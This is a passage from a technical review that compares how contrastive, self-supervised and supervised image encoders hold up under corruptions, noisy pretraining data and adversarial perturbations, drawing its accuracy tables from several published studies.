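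The researchers also fine-tuned most of these networks, adjusting all the weights for ten passes over each dataset. This brought the clean accuracies closer together and changed the ranking. MoCo-v2 (b) now had a smaller drop than the supervised network on CIFAR-10 (9.0% against 11.3%) and CIFAR-100 (17.8% against 21.5%), and their clean accuracies were within about a point of each other. This is the study's best evidence for a loss with negative pairs. SimCLR-v2, which also uses negative pairs, still didn't beat the supervised network on CIFAR-10. Barlow Twins went from one of the smallest drops to the largest, though the researchers fine-tuned it with a different optimiser.

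Because fine-tuning changes the encoder, these results are better evidence of how well its weights adapt to a new dataset than of how stable its original vectors were.

### Distorted references

The study's wording suggests that the probe's reference images had the same distortion as the test images, and some of the results support this. Barlow Twins' accuracy on Aircraft rose from 39.2% to 43.1% when a gamma of 0.2 brightened the photographs. Brightening the entire dataset could have made some details easier to see, whereas a gain would be odd if the probe had compared bright test photographs with ordinary references.

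The fine-tuning results support the same conclusion. The supervised network reached 77.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with their 64 tiles rearranged, which seems unlikely for a network fine-tuned only on intact images.

The experiment therefore most likely shows how much class information survives a distortion that the classifier was also trained on. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a camera develops a fault after the classifier is in use.

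Shi and colleagues deliberately retrained the probe on shifted data. They expected supervised encoders to do worse because a label-driven objective rewards only features that help predict the training labels, while an objective driven by the input itself may preserve others that become useful after the data change. They tested this on synthetic and realistic shifts, including modified datasets in which they could set the size of the shift, and found that unsupervised representations generalised better than supervised ones under a wide variety of shifts.

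The unsupervised group included autoencoders as well as joint-embedding methods, so this result is stronger evidence for learning without labels than for a contrastive loss. Many of the shifts also had little to do with noise, since images from a new hospital or continent differ in content as well as quality.

### More spread within each class

*Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* gives a related explanation for its results. A supervised network can do well by giving all dogs nearly the same vector. A contrastive network has to tell individual dogs apart, so it may also represent details such as coat colour and fur texture. If a distortion destroys the dog's outline, the network could still recognise the dog from these details.

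The researchers looked for this difference by training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and measuring how widely the networks' vectors spread over the sphere. They used Wang and Isola's uniformity measure with the sign reversed, so higher values mean more spread. MoCo-v2's value approached 3 during training, while supervised networks, with or without a contrastive loss, stayed between about 1.25 and 2.2. The vectors within each class also spread out during MoCo-v2's training but moved closer together in the supervised networks.

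They then changed the supervised loss to reward spread slightly, or to penalise it. The table shows kNN accuracy after 200 passes over the data:

| Supervised training | Uniformity | Clean | Gamma 5 | Pixels rearranged in tiles | Tiles rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread penalised | 1.12 | 94.56% | 71.50% | 36.15% | 37.88% |
| Standard | 1.98 | 94.18% | 72.85% | 37.85% | 39.70% |
| Spread rewarded | 2.69 | 94.21% | 74.47% | 42.22% | 44.34% |

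This experiment is more convincing than the comparison of downloaded encoders. Clean accuracy barely changed, so the choice of robustness measure hardly matters. Raising and lowering uniformity also had opposite effects on accuracy under all three distortions.

However, the experiment shows only that more spread can help a supervised network, not that spread is why the downloaded joint-embedding encoders had smaller drops. The added term spreads out all the vectors in a batch, so the experiment can't separate the effects of spread within classes from those of spread between them. It also covers just one small network, one dataset and three distortions.

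### ImageNet-C favours labels

Islam and colleagues trained five ResNet-50 networks on clean ImageNet for 400 epochs. One used cross-entropy, the standard loss for supervised classification. Another used MoCo-v2's contrastive loss without labels, and a third used Khosla and colleagues' supervised contrastive loss (SupCon). The other two each combined MoCo-v2's loss with one of the supervised losses. All the classifiers learned from clean images, so the corruptions in ImageNet-C were new to them.

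The relative drops below follow from the published accuracies and error rates. These errors are plain percentages, without the division by AlexNet's errors.

| Training loss | Clean accuracy | Error on ImageNet-C | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 76.60% | 60.80% | 48.8% |
| MoCo-v2 | 66.07% | 68.87% | 52.9% |
| SupCon | 77.32% | 54.23% | 40.8% |
| Cross-entropy + MoCo-v2 | 77.47% | 54.27% | 41.0% |
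| SupCon + MoCo-v2 | 77.11% | 54.40% | 40.9% |

Islam and colleagues conclude that contrastive losses generally improve robustness. That fairly describes the three networks that combined a contrastive loss with labels, but MoCo-v2, which used no labels, did worse than cross-entropy by both measures. Its accuracy fell by slightly fewer percentage points, 34.9 against 37.4, but it started more than 10 points lower. The ranking was the same on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. MoCo-v2 reached 26.5%, cross-entropy 35.8% and SupCon 42.0%.

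These results may conflict with the kNN results because corruption moves MoCo-v2's vectors across the boundaries a classifier learned from clean images, even though the vectors still contain much of the class information. A kNN test with distorted reference images would hide this problem. Another possible reason is that ImageNet-C uses the same 1,000 classes that the supervised networks learned, while the kNN tests used other datasets, on which supervised training has less of an advantage. Running both kinds of probe on the same encoders and corruptions would help to separate these explanations.

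SupCon's good result is hard to reconcile with the idea that spread within classes explains robustness, because the CIFAR-10 measurements showed SupCon compressing its classes much as ordinary supervised training does. In Islam and colleagues' two-dimensional maps of ImageNet vectors, however, SupCon's classes formed broader clusters than cross-entropy's. The maps were drawn with t-SNE, which doesn't preserve distances reliably, so the direct measurements on CIFAR-10 deserve more weight. But CIFAR-10 is a much smaller dataset, and SupCon may behave differently on ImageNet.

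### A supervised baseline on another scale

Chhipa, Holmgren and colleagues (2023), in *Can Self-Supervised Representation Learning Methods Withstand Distribution Shifts and Corruptions?*, tested six self-supervised ResNet-50 encoders on all 19 ImageNet-C corruptions, including the four normally set aside for tuning. They froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier on clean images. They report error figures from 70.5 for SwAV to 76.0 for SimCLR, alongside 76.7 for a supervised ResNet-50, so all six self-supervised encoders appear at first to beat the supervised one.

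The supervised figure is Hendrycks and Dietterich's mean corruption error, which is scaled by AlexNet's errors. The self-supervised figures appear to be plain error rates, since five of the six match the average errors in a separate table of the paper. Measured the same way, Islam and colleagues' cross-entropy network had an error of 60.8%, well below all six. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different sets of corruptions, but it removes the apparent advantage of self-supervised learning.

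The results are more useful for comparing the six encoders with one another. SimCLR, the only one trained with negative pairs, had the highest error on both corrupted and clean images. SwAV had the lowest error on corrupted images, even though DINO was about 5 points more accurate on clean ones. Pretraining ranged from 100 epochs for SimSiam to 800 for DINO, so the ranking reflects more than the choice of objective. When Chhipa and colleagues replaced DINO's ResNet-50 with a small vision transformer, the error fell for every type of corruption.

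### The loss or the augmentations

Islam and colleagues trained their cross-entropy network with random crops and flips. For the networks that used MoCo-v2's loss, they added colour changes, greyscale conversion and Gaussian blur. These additions overlap with ImageNet-C's corruptions, so those networks had already trained on changes similar to some in the test. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* found that augmentations help most when they resemble the test corruptions. It also notes that the extra corruptions ImageNet-C provides for tuning resemble those in the main test, so tuning on them wouldn't reveal that the gains depend on this resemblance.

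Stronger augmentations weren't enough by themselves, since MoCo-v2 had them and still did worse than cross-entropy. But they could explain some of the gain from adding MoCo-v2's loss to cross-entropy, because that step also changed the augmentations.

Islam and colleagues trained a cross-entropy network with the stronger augmentations and tested how well it transferred to 12 other datasets. The augmentations raised a linear classifier's average accuracy only from 75.67% to 75.91%, while adding MoCo-v2's loss as well raised it to 80.19%. The loss therefore mattered much more than the augmentations for transfer to new tasks. This doesn't settle which matters more on ImageNet-C, where the augmentations overlap with the test corruptions.

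Two supervised vision transformers in *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* give a better idea of how much the training recipe can matter. The original ViT used fairly light augmentation, and DeiT, a later recipe for the same kind of network, uses much heavier augmentation. The table gives their kNN results on CIFAR-10, alongside those for two joint-embedding encoders:

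| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Drop under gamma changes | Drop under rearrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (supervised) | 94.23% | 18.4% | 39.3% |
| DeiT (supervised) | 95.37% | 3.8% | 35.7% |
| MoCo v3 | 96.16% | 3.2% | 32.8% |
| DINO | 96.68% | 3.0% | 29.8% |

The joint-embedding encoders look far more robust than ViT to changes in gamma, but they keep little of that advantage over DeiT, even though DeiT learned from labels. DeiT's improvement over ViT evidently didn't require a contrastive loss, but it can't all be credited to augmentation because the two models differ in other ways too. Gamma distortion isn't a standard augmentation, but it changes brightness and contrast, as the usual colour augmentations do.

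The advantage under rearrangement is harder to explain by augmentation, because standard augmentations don't shuffle tiles or pixels. MoCo v3 and DINO had drops about 3 and 6 points smaller than DeiT's, even though they started from slightly higher clean accuracies. Averaged over all six distortions, the four encoders also ranked in the same order on CIFAR-100 and STL-10. Something other than training on similar images seems to help, though it could still be another part of the training recipe.

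The ResNet-50 results don't show the same advantage for SimCLR-v2. On the CIFAR datasets and STL-10, its average drop under gamma changes was 14%, compared with 17% and 15% for the two supervised encoders. Under rearrangement, its average drop was 47%, compared with 45% and 48%. The supervised encoders differed from each other by about as much as they differed from SimCLR-v2.

### Changing only the loss

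Comparisons that hold the augmentations fixed avoid this problem, but few of them test corrupted images. *Variational Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compares SupCon with a new loss, VarCon, using the augmentations and network designs of earlier contrastive work. SupCon compares each image with the others in the batch, while VarCon compares it with the average vector of each class. VarCon also adjusts how strongly it pulls an image towards its class according to how confidently the network classifies that image.

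With a ResNet-50, VarCon beat SupCon on ImageNet-C by 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points across the five corruption severities. It also led by 0.64 points on clean images, so much of the advantage may come from better classification overall rather than greater robustness. The authors attribute the advantage to VarCon's treatment of features as distributions, but the encoder still outputs a single vector per image. The corruption test compared only these two supervised contrastive losses, with no network trained on cross-entropy, so it doesn't show whether either beats ordinary supervised training.

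In the same paper, augmentation affected clean accuracy more than the loss did. Replacing SimCLR-style augmentations with AutoAugment, a set of image changes chosen by an automated search, raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.90 points for SupCon and 1.13 for VarCon. Switching from SupCon to VarCon raised it by 0.41 points with SimCLR-style augmentations and 0.64 with AutoAugment. If the loss and the augmentation change together, the loss's smaller effect is easy to misjudge.

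Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, made a closer comparison with cross-entropy. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with only random crops and flips, and added a SupCon term to the loss of one of them. They then tested both on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images:

| Test images | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy + SupCon |
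|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.82% | 86.19% |
| Mean of 19 corruptions | 68.33% | 69.13% |
| Mean of five kinds of blur | 70.89% | 71.74% |
| Mean of four kinds of noise | 51.53% | 51.13% |
| Gaussian noise | 45.07% | 42.59% |

The blur row averages Gaussian, defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur. The SupCon term raised accuracy by 0.80 points on corrupted images and 1.37 points on clean ones, so the relative drop in accuracy under corruption rose slightly, from 19.4% to 19.8%. The network became more accurate but not more stable, and it got worse under Gaussian noise, the corruption closest to what people usually mean by a noisy image.

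Ranabhat and colleagues also report results for a push-pull network, which modifies the convolutional layers with a design inspired by inhibition in the visual system. It reached 62.90% under Gaussian noise, almost 18 points more than the cross-entropy network, but scored about 2 points lower on clean images. Sensitivity to noise can evidently be reduced a great deal on this benchmark, although the SupCon term did not achieve such a reduction.

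This experiment is small, and its networks were not especially well trained. Its cross-entropy network scored over 9 points lower on clean CIFAR-10 images than the standard ResNet-18 in the uniformity experiment, which reached 94.18%. This experiment also tests SupCon as an addition to cross-entropy, so it provides little evidence about contrastive training without labels.

Still, its result fits with the uniformity experiment, which also changed only the loss. Rewarding spread made a supervised network more accurate on distorted images, while adding SupCon, which pulls each class together, did not improve stability. If that pattern holds on larger datasets, SupCon's advantage on ImageNet-C may come more from its augmentations than from its loss. Running Islam and colleagues' strongly augmented cross-entropy network on ImageNet-C would test this directly.

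## What happens when the pretraining inputs are themselves noisy?

A laboratory with a poor microscope may have no clean images for pretraining, so its encoder has to learn from the same kind of degraded images it will later classify. Supervised training has usually worked better than joint-embedding training in this setting, the reverse of their ranking in the kNN tests on encoders pretrained on clean photographs. The main exceptions are when the training images are synthetic or the classes are imbalanced.

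### One distortion for the whole dataset

*Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* applied one fixed distortion at a time to all of CIFAR-10, training and test images alike, and trained ResNet-18 networks on the result from scratch. The test images therefore hold no surprises, and the experiment measures how well each method learns from damaged images. The table gives accuracies, with the average relative drop in the last column:

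| Training | Clean | Gamma 0.2 | Tiles rearranged, 4×4 | Tiles rearranged, 8×8 | Pixels rearranged in tiles, 4×4 | Pixels rearranged in tiles, 8×8 | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 89.53% | 87.36% | 76.06% | 65.88% | 65.94% | 77.49% | 16.7% |
| MoCo-v2 | 88.73% | 85.84% | 67.18% | 60.51% | 63.35% | 76.90% | 20.3% |
| BYOL | 88.39% | 82.72% | 67.47% | 60.63% | 62.64% | 75.15% | 21.1% |
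| Barlow Twins | 88.89% | 80.49% | 68.34% | 61.13% | 62.53% | 75.28% | 21.7% |
| DINO | 84.75% | 69.27% | 64.26% | 55.83% | 58.57% | 68.96% | 25.2% |

All the networks except DINO start with scores within about a point of one another, so the relative drop is a fair measure here. The supervised network's lead is widest when the tiles are shuffled, but MoCo-v2 matches it when only the pixels within small tiles are shuffled.

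Chance and poor tuning don't explain the gap. In a later version of the same study, *Contrastive Learning Relies More on Spatial Inductive Bias Than Supervised Learning*, Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2023) repeated MoCo-v2's training and got standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.4 points. When they tuned both methods separately for each distortion, the average drops were still 16.2% for supervised training and 19.4% for MoCo-v2. They also tested SupCon, which lost 22.1% over the four rearrangements, compared with 20.3% for the supervised network and 24.5% for MoCo-v2.

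The gap grows on larger images. In the 2022 version, MoCo-v2 lost an average of 28.0% on ImageNet-100 under eight distortions. The paper prints 6.65% for supervised training, but that is the average of the two gamma settings alone. Over all eight distortions, the supervised network lost 11.0%. The 2023 version leaves this experiment out and reports one on the full ImageNet instead:

| Network and training | Clean | Tiles rearranged, 4×4 | Pixels rearranged in tiles, 64×64 | Average drop |
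|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 71.79% | 62.59% | 66.24% | 10.3% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 64.06% | 35.02% | 57.63% | 27.7% |
| ResNet-50, BYOL | 64.19% | 35.00% | 58.72% | 27.0% |
| ViT-Base, supervised | 68.73% | 53.77% | 64.14% | 14.2% |
| ViT-Base, MoCo v3 | 57.79% | 25.04% | 48.61% | 36.3% |

Clean accuracies differ by 7 to 11 points here, which is far too little to explain why MoCo-v2 lost 45% of its accuracy when the tiles were rearranged while the supervised network lost 13%.

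Rearranging tiles is an unrealistic distortion, though, and the evidence on more realistic ones is more limited. On ImageNet-100, the supervised network lost 4.5% and 8.8% under the two gamma settings, while MoCo-v2 lost 10.2% and 15.6%. Yet the 2023 version reports no clear difference between the two kinds of training under gamma distortion, and presents its result as one about spatial structure. It also reports that shot noise, defocus blur and JPEG compression in the training images lowered the uniformity of MoCo-v2's vectors by only 5.0%, compared with 12.2% for the rearrangements. However, uniformity is an indirect measure, and an encoder trained on noisy images can spread its vectors widely by representing the noise.

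### Cropping an image that is already scrambled

Zhong's team attributes the drop in performance when image tiles are rearranged to random cropping. Two crops of an ordinary dog photograph usually show neighbouring parts of the dog, normally arranged. If the tiles are shuffled before cropping, each crop contains an arbitrary selection of tiles, some of them cut through, and two crops of one image may have little in common. A joint-embedding method can learn only from what the crops share, whereas a supervised network still has the label and can even train without cropping.

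To test this, the researchers reversed the order, so that the software augmented each image first and scrambled it afterwards. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, from a kNN probe for MoCo-v2:

| Training | Order | Tiles, 4×4 | Tiles, 8×8 | Pixels in tiles, 4×4 | Pixels in tiles, 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 | Scramble, then augment | 65.43% | 59.49% | 59.62% | 70.14% |
| MoCo-v2 | Augment, then scramble | 77.63% | 73.48% | 78.12% | 81.25% |
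| Supervised | Scramble, then augment | 76.06% | 65.88% | 65.94% | 77.49% |
| Supervised | Augment, then scramble | 85.92% | 80.58% | 83.61% | 89.96% |

This MoCo-v2 encoder reached 82.55% on clean images, so the new order reduced the drop on the 4×4 tiles from 20.7% to 6.0%. The 2022 version presented this as support for the cropping account.

The supervised network improved nearly as much, which the cropping account alone doesn't predict. The 2023 version adds that when scrambling comes last, the tile borders fall in the same places in every image, so a network can learn the fixed pattern and undo it. The new order therefore both removes the damage from cropping and makes the scrambling easier to undo, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

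Another experiment suggests that learning the pattern matters. When every image had its own random rearrangement of 4×4 tiles, leaving no common pattern to learn, the supervised ResNet-18 lost 20.7% and MoCo-v2 lost 25.3%. With one fixed rearrangement, they lost 15.0% and 24.3%. About half of the supervised network's lead thus seems to come from exploiting the fixed pattern, and cropping is still a reasonable explanation for the rest.

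### Synthetic images

The ranking flips again when the training images come from a generator. The 2022 version used a generative adversarial network (GAN), trained on CIFAR-10, to produce a synthetic copy of the dataset of the same size. Averaged over three tests, replacing the real training images with this copy cost the supervised network 7.71% of its accuracy and MoCo-v2 only 0.93%. On real CIFAR-10 test images, the supervised network fell from 87.8% to 80.0% and MoCo-v2 from 82.6% to 82.2%, so MoCo-v2 ended up ahead. (The paper's text gives drops of 8.44% and 2.58% for this test, but its table implies 8.88% and 0.48%.)

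A plausible reason is that the generator works from class names. If a request for a cat produces something closer to a dog, the image has a misleading label, and only supervised training uses the label. The problem would then be partly one of wrong labels, which contrastive pretraining is known to help with.

Labels also explain why a skewed mix of classes harms MoCo-v2 less than it harms a supervised network. MoCo-v2 lost 0.71% of its accuracy, and the supervised network 3.17%, when trained on a subset of ImageNet with many images of some classes and as few as five of others instead of a balanced subset. The supervised network was still far more accurate, at 44.90% against 32.13%.

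### Gaussian noise

None of these experiments trained on grainy images and reported the accuracy. Jeong and Hero (2025), in *Generalizing Supervised Contrastive learning*, did so with CIFAR-10, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 70 to pixel values that run from 0 to 255. They trained ResNet-18 encoders for 500 epochs and then fitted linear classifiers:

| Training | Clean images | Noisy images | Relative drop |
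|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.79% | 68.28% | 26.4% |
| SupCon | 93.47% | 56.53% | 39.5% |
| SimCLR | 84.36% | 41.01% | 51.4% |

The best result, 70.17%, came from a variant of cross-entropy designed for wrong labels. The best of several supervised contrastive losses reached 59.14%. This contrastive loss compares each image with the median vector of its class instead of the average, which makes it less sensitive to outliers.

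Jeong and Hero attribute SimCLR's poor result to the fact that it relies on image similarity and uses no labels. SimCLR may have matched views by their shared grain, whereas most of SupCon's positive pairs come from different photographs, which don't share grain. This doesn't explain why SupCon trails cross-entropy by almost 12 points when it was slightly ahead on clean images.

The experiment covers one noise level on one small dataset. All the losses used the same learning rate, and those with a temperature used the same temperature, so tuning each loss separately might have narrowed the gaps. But the 27-point difference between cross-entropy and SimCLR is large, and it is consistent with Van Assel and colleagues' fog and frost experiments on the same dataset.

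### Losses that tolerate unrelated pairs

*Robust Contrastive Learning against Noisy Views* (Chuang, Hjelm and colleagues, 2022) proposes changing the loss to handle positive pairs that share no useful information, such as a crop of a dog and a crop of the sky above it, or a video clip and the music dubbed over it. InfoNCE gives the most weight to the positive pairs with the lowest similarity, which are likely to include these unrelated pairs.

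Their loss, RINCE, has an adjustable exponent q between 0 and 1. With s⁺ for the positive's similarity and s⁻ for a negative's, both already divided by the temperature, it reads:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{e^{q s^+}}{q} + \frac{\Big(\lambda\big(e^{s^+} + \sum_i e^{s_i^-}\big)\Big)^q}{q}$$

The constant λ sets the weight of the negatives. As q approaches 0, the gradient becomes that of InfoNCE. To see what q does, take one negative with s⁻ = 0, set λ to 0.5, and compare a related pair (s⁺ = 2) with an unrelated one (s⁺ = −2). The strength of the pull on each pair, meaning the size of the gradient with respect to s⁺, is:

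| q | Related pair | Unrelated pair |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (InfoNCE) | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 3.69 | 0.07 |

InfoNCE pulls about seven times as hard on the unrelated pair as on the related one. At q = 1, the related pair gets about 55 times the pull of the unrelated one. Chuang and colleagues use q values from 0.1 to 0.5, because a high q also gives little weight to difficult pairs that do belong together, which can be the most informative.

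The theoretical case for the loss borrows from work on wrong labels. One can treat contrastive training as deciding whether two views belong together, so that an unrelated positive pair is an example with the wrong answer attached. At q = 1 the loss is symmetric, which means that for any score, the losses for the answers "yes" and "no" add up to a constant. For non-negative symmetric losses, earlier work had shown that if each answer is wrong with probability at most η, below one half, then training on the wrong answers gives a true risk of at most

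$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-2\eta}$$

where ε is the lowest risk achievable. With 30% wrong answers, the bound is 2.5 times ε. Chuang and colleagues extend this result to losses that can be negative, as theirs can.

RINCE needs no clean data and no estimate of which pairs are bad, and the RINCE paper reports gains on images, video and graphs. But RINCE addresses unrelated views, which are a different problem from grain. A very grainy view of a dog may have a low similarity to its partner, and RINCE would then weaken the pull that trains the encoder to ignore grain. In Jeong and Hero's test on noisy images, self-supervised RINCE reached 37.50%, below SimCLR's 41.01%, and supervised RINCE reached 40.33%, far below SupCon.

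### A teacher that has seen the clean image

If clean images are available, an encoder can learn directly what a noisy image ought to look like in representation space. Ravula, Jordan and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Problems Leveraging Pre-trained Contrastive Representations*, begin with two copies of CLIP's image encoder. The teacher, R, stays frozen and receives the clean image x. The student, S, receives a distorted copy A(x), with a new random distortion in every batch. Training minimises

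$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp\big(\langle S(A(x_i)), R(x_i)\rangle/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(\langle S(A(x_i)), R(x_j)\rangle/\tau\big)}$$

which is InfoNCE with the teacher's vector for the same image as the positive and its vectors for the other images as negatives. The grain appears on only one side of each pair, so it can't help with the matching. Afterwards, the researchers freeze the student and train a linear classifier on labelled, distorted images.

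They compared this with a ResNet-101 of the same size, pretrained on ImageNet with labels and then fine-tuned on distorted ImageNet-100 images:

| Distortion | Supervised | Student, all labels | Student, 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of pixels missing | 74.12% | 82.96% | 79.87% |
| Gaussian noise, weakest | 82.23% | 84.46% | 80.99% |
| Gaussian noise, strongest | 71.43% | 76.23% | 73.14% |
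| Gaussian blur, strongest | 68.94% | 77.80% | 74.84% |

The student's lead can't all be due to the contrastive loss, because CLIP had learned from far more images than the supervised network. A closer test kept the teacher and changed only the loss. On images with 90% to 99% of their pixels missing, the contrastive loss did better than minimising the distance between student and teacher. The frozen teacher already prevents collapse, so the negative examples evidently help in some other way.

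This remedy makes the strongest assumptions about clean data. It requires the teacher's representation of the clean version of every training image, and the type of distortion must be known. The severity matters less, since students trained on mild noise still beat the supervised network on stronger noise. Someone who can simulate the distortion could use clean photographs from another source, but the student may not transfer well. On chest X-rays with Gaussian noise, a student trained on ImageNet-100 reached 79.74%, below the supervised baseline's 83.54%.

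### From denoised to noisy images

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Ditch the Denoiser*, replace the clean images with denoised ones, so their method can start from a noisy dataset alone. They apply it mainly to DINOv2, a successor to DINO that also has no negative pairs:

1. A denoiser learns from the noisy images. The one they use samples two smaller images from neighbouring pixels of each photograph and learns to predict one from the other. The noise in the two differs, so only the picture is predictable.
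2. The encoder trains on the denoised dataset, for 140 of 200 epochs in the basic version.
3. Training restarts on the original noisy images, with the encoder's weights kept and the learning-rate schedule reset.
4. The engineers discard the denoiser, and the encoder takes noisy images directly.

Very strong noise can undo what the encoder learned in the denoised stage. For such cases, Lu and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the encoder from that stage as an extra teacher. The frozen copy receives the denoised version of each image, and an added loss keeps the student's output for the noisy version close to the frozen copy's. The student and the frozen copy have to come from the same training run, because otherwise their outputs don't correspond.

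On ImageNet-100, with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation equals the whole brightness range, a linear probe gave these accuracies:

| Training images | 200 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy only | 35.8% | 56.8% |
| Denoised, then noisy | 47.9% | 59.0% |
| Denoised, then noisy, with frozen teacher | 54.6% | 59.6% |
| Denoised only, denoiser kept for testing | 57.0% | 60.5% |
| Clean images throughout | 74.1% | 81.4% |

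The schedule's advantage over plain noisy training shrinks from 12.1 points to 2.2 as training gets longer. Much of the apparent damage from noise was therefore slow learning, at least for DINOv2, and a comparison that stops early could exaggerate how much noise harms a self-supervised method. But longer training doesn't remove all the damage, since DINOv2 reached only 76.5% after 1,000 epochs even with much milder noise.

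On the full ImageNet, the frozen-teacher schedule raised accuracy under the same extreme noise from 51.0% to 55.8%, although the teacher had trained on denoised images for 70 epochs past the point where the student branched off. SimCLR reached 34.2% when trained only on noisy images, down from 60.1% on clean ones.

Methods with negative pairs gained less from the schedule than DINOv2 did. Under moderate noise on ImageNet-100, it raised SimCLR from 59.0% to 61.1%, MoCo v3 from 52.2% to 55.3%, and DINOv2 from 55.4% to 68.1%. Training and testing on denoised images worked better still for both contrastive methods, with SimCLR reaching 64.3% and MoCo v3 60.4%. On the fluorescence images of cells, by contrast, denoising alone barely helped SimCLR, but the noise there was real and depended on the signal.

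Lu and colleagues' method needs no clean images, but it needs a denoiser that works on the noise in question, and they tested it only on synthetic noise. When to switch from denoised to noisy images also has to be tuned. Discarding the denoiser is useful as well as convenient, because an encoder trained only on denoised images can inherit the denoiser's mistakes. When the 1,000-epoch encoders from the extreme-noise experiment classified clean photographs, the one trained only on denoised images scored 56.7%, while the one trained only on noisy images scored 58.8%. The schedule with the frozen teacher did best, at 59.4%.

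## Do contrastive encoders withstand perturbations chosen to fool them?

Contrastive encoders do not withstand these perturbations without special training, and neither do other image encoders. Researchers disagree about whether contrastive encoders are more or less fragile than supervised ones, but all of them fail badly, and the differences between them are small by comparison.

### Why random noise is a weak test

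A standard ImageNet classifier receives 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Suppose that changing the i-th number by δ_i changes the classifier's margin, its score for the right class minus its best wrong score, by w_iδ_i. If no number may change by more than ε, the largest possible damage and the typical effect of random changes of size ε are

$$\text{worst case: } \epsilon\sum_i |w_i| \qquad\qquad \text{random signs: } \epsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2}$$

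The effects of random changes mostly cancel out, while the worst perturbation shifts every input value in the harmful direction. In a linear model with 150,528 input values and weights of equal size, the worst perturbation changes the output √150,528, or about 388, times as much as random noise of the same size. Random noise would have to exceed the whole brightness range to match a worst-case change of one brightness level out of 255. Real networks aren't linear and their weights are unequal, so 388 is only an illustration. Contrastive augmentations are also random, so training on them does little to reduce sensitivity to the worst perturbation.

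Worst-case stability doesn't guarantee stability to ordinary corruptions either. A classifier that tolerates every change of up to one brightness level per pixel also tolerates grain within that limit, but fog can change pixels by far more.

Researchers measure worst-case robustness by searching for a perturbation of each test image, within a fixed limit, that makes the classifier fail. They then report the accuracy that remains. A weak search can miss such perturbations and overestimate robustness, so many studies use AutoAttack, a standard combination of four searches.

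### Negative pairs from the same class

Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, trained ResNet-50 networks for 1,000 epochs with nearly the same augmentations. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack with a limit of 1/255 of the brightness range:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
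|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.4% | 18.6% | 74.9% | 13.6% |
| SupCon | 95.5% | 24.3% | 76.3% | 11.9% |
| SimCLR | 92.7% | 13.7% | 68.9% | 8.7% |

SimCLR has the lowest clean accuracy, but low clean accuracy can't explain a similar result on video. On the action-recognition dataset UCF101, a contrastive network and a supervised one had almost equal clean accuracy (60.2% and 59.4%), but their accuracy fell to 3.7% and 12.6%, respectively, under AutoAttack.

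Gupta's team blames false negatives, which are negative pairs that show the same class. In a CIFAR-10 batch, about a tenth of the negatives for a dog are other dogs, and the loss pushes them away. This spreads the dogs out, so more of them end up near the boundary with another class, where a small perturbation is enough to cause a mistake. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the average distance between images of different classes was 1.98 times the distance within a class for SupCon, but 1.19 times for SimCLR.

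To test this explanation, the researchers stopped using a negative when its similarity to the anchor exceeded a threshold. The threshold started at 0.99, when the encoder's similarities were still unreliable, and fell to 0.7 during training. SimCLR's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 13.7% to 19.3%. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 68% in the gap to SupCon, refers to relative accuracy drop under a single-step search on CIFAR-10. The experiment is good evidence that false negatives contribute to the problem, but the improved network still misclassified about four out of five perturbed images, even with perturbations limited to one brightness level.

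The team tested published networks on ImageNet. When AutoAttack could change pixel values by at most a quarter of a brightness level, accuracy fell to 4.4% for SimCLR, 10.8% for SwAV, 16.2% for the supervised ResNet-50 and 17.3% for BYOL. Neither BYOL nor SwAV uses negatives, but SwAV forces images to spread evenly over its clusters, so its result fits an explanation based on uniformity better than one based on negatives alone.

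### Why the corruption results disagree

Gupta and colleagues also tested the ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-C, concentrating on the mildest severity. SimCLR's accuracy drop was 33% larger than the supervised network's and SwAV's was 12% larger, while BYOL's was about the same. SimCLR did well on brightness and contrast, which its augmentations vary. These results seem to contradict the kNN tests on frozen encoders, but the two studies asked different things of the networks:

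| | Gupta and colleagues | *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive models with negatives | SimCLR | SimCLR-v2, MoCo-v2 |
| Test images | ImageNet, the pretraining dataset | Five other datasets |
| Classifier | Published ImageNet classifier | kNN probe |
| Distortion | 15 standard corruptions, mostly mild | Gamma changes and shuffling, often severe |
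| Images the classifier learned from | Ordinary | Probably distorted like the test images |
| Measure | Relative accuracy drop | Relative accuracy drop |

The formula is the same, so it can't be the cause. The most important difference is probably whether the classifier learned from ordinary or distorted images. That difference may also explain why Islam and colleagues' MoCo-v2 network did worse than a supervised one on ImageNet-C.

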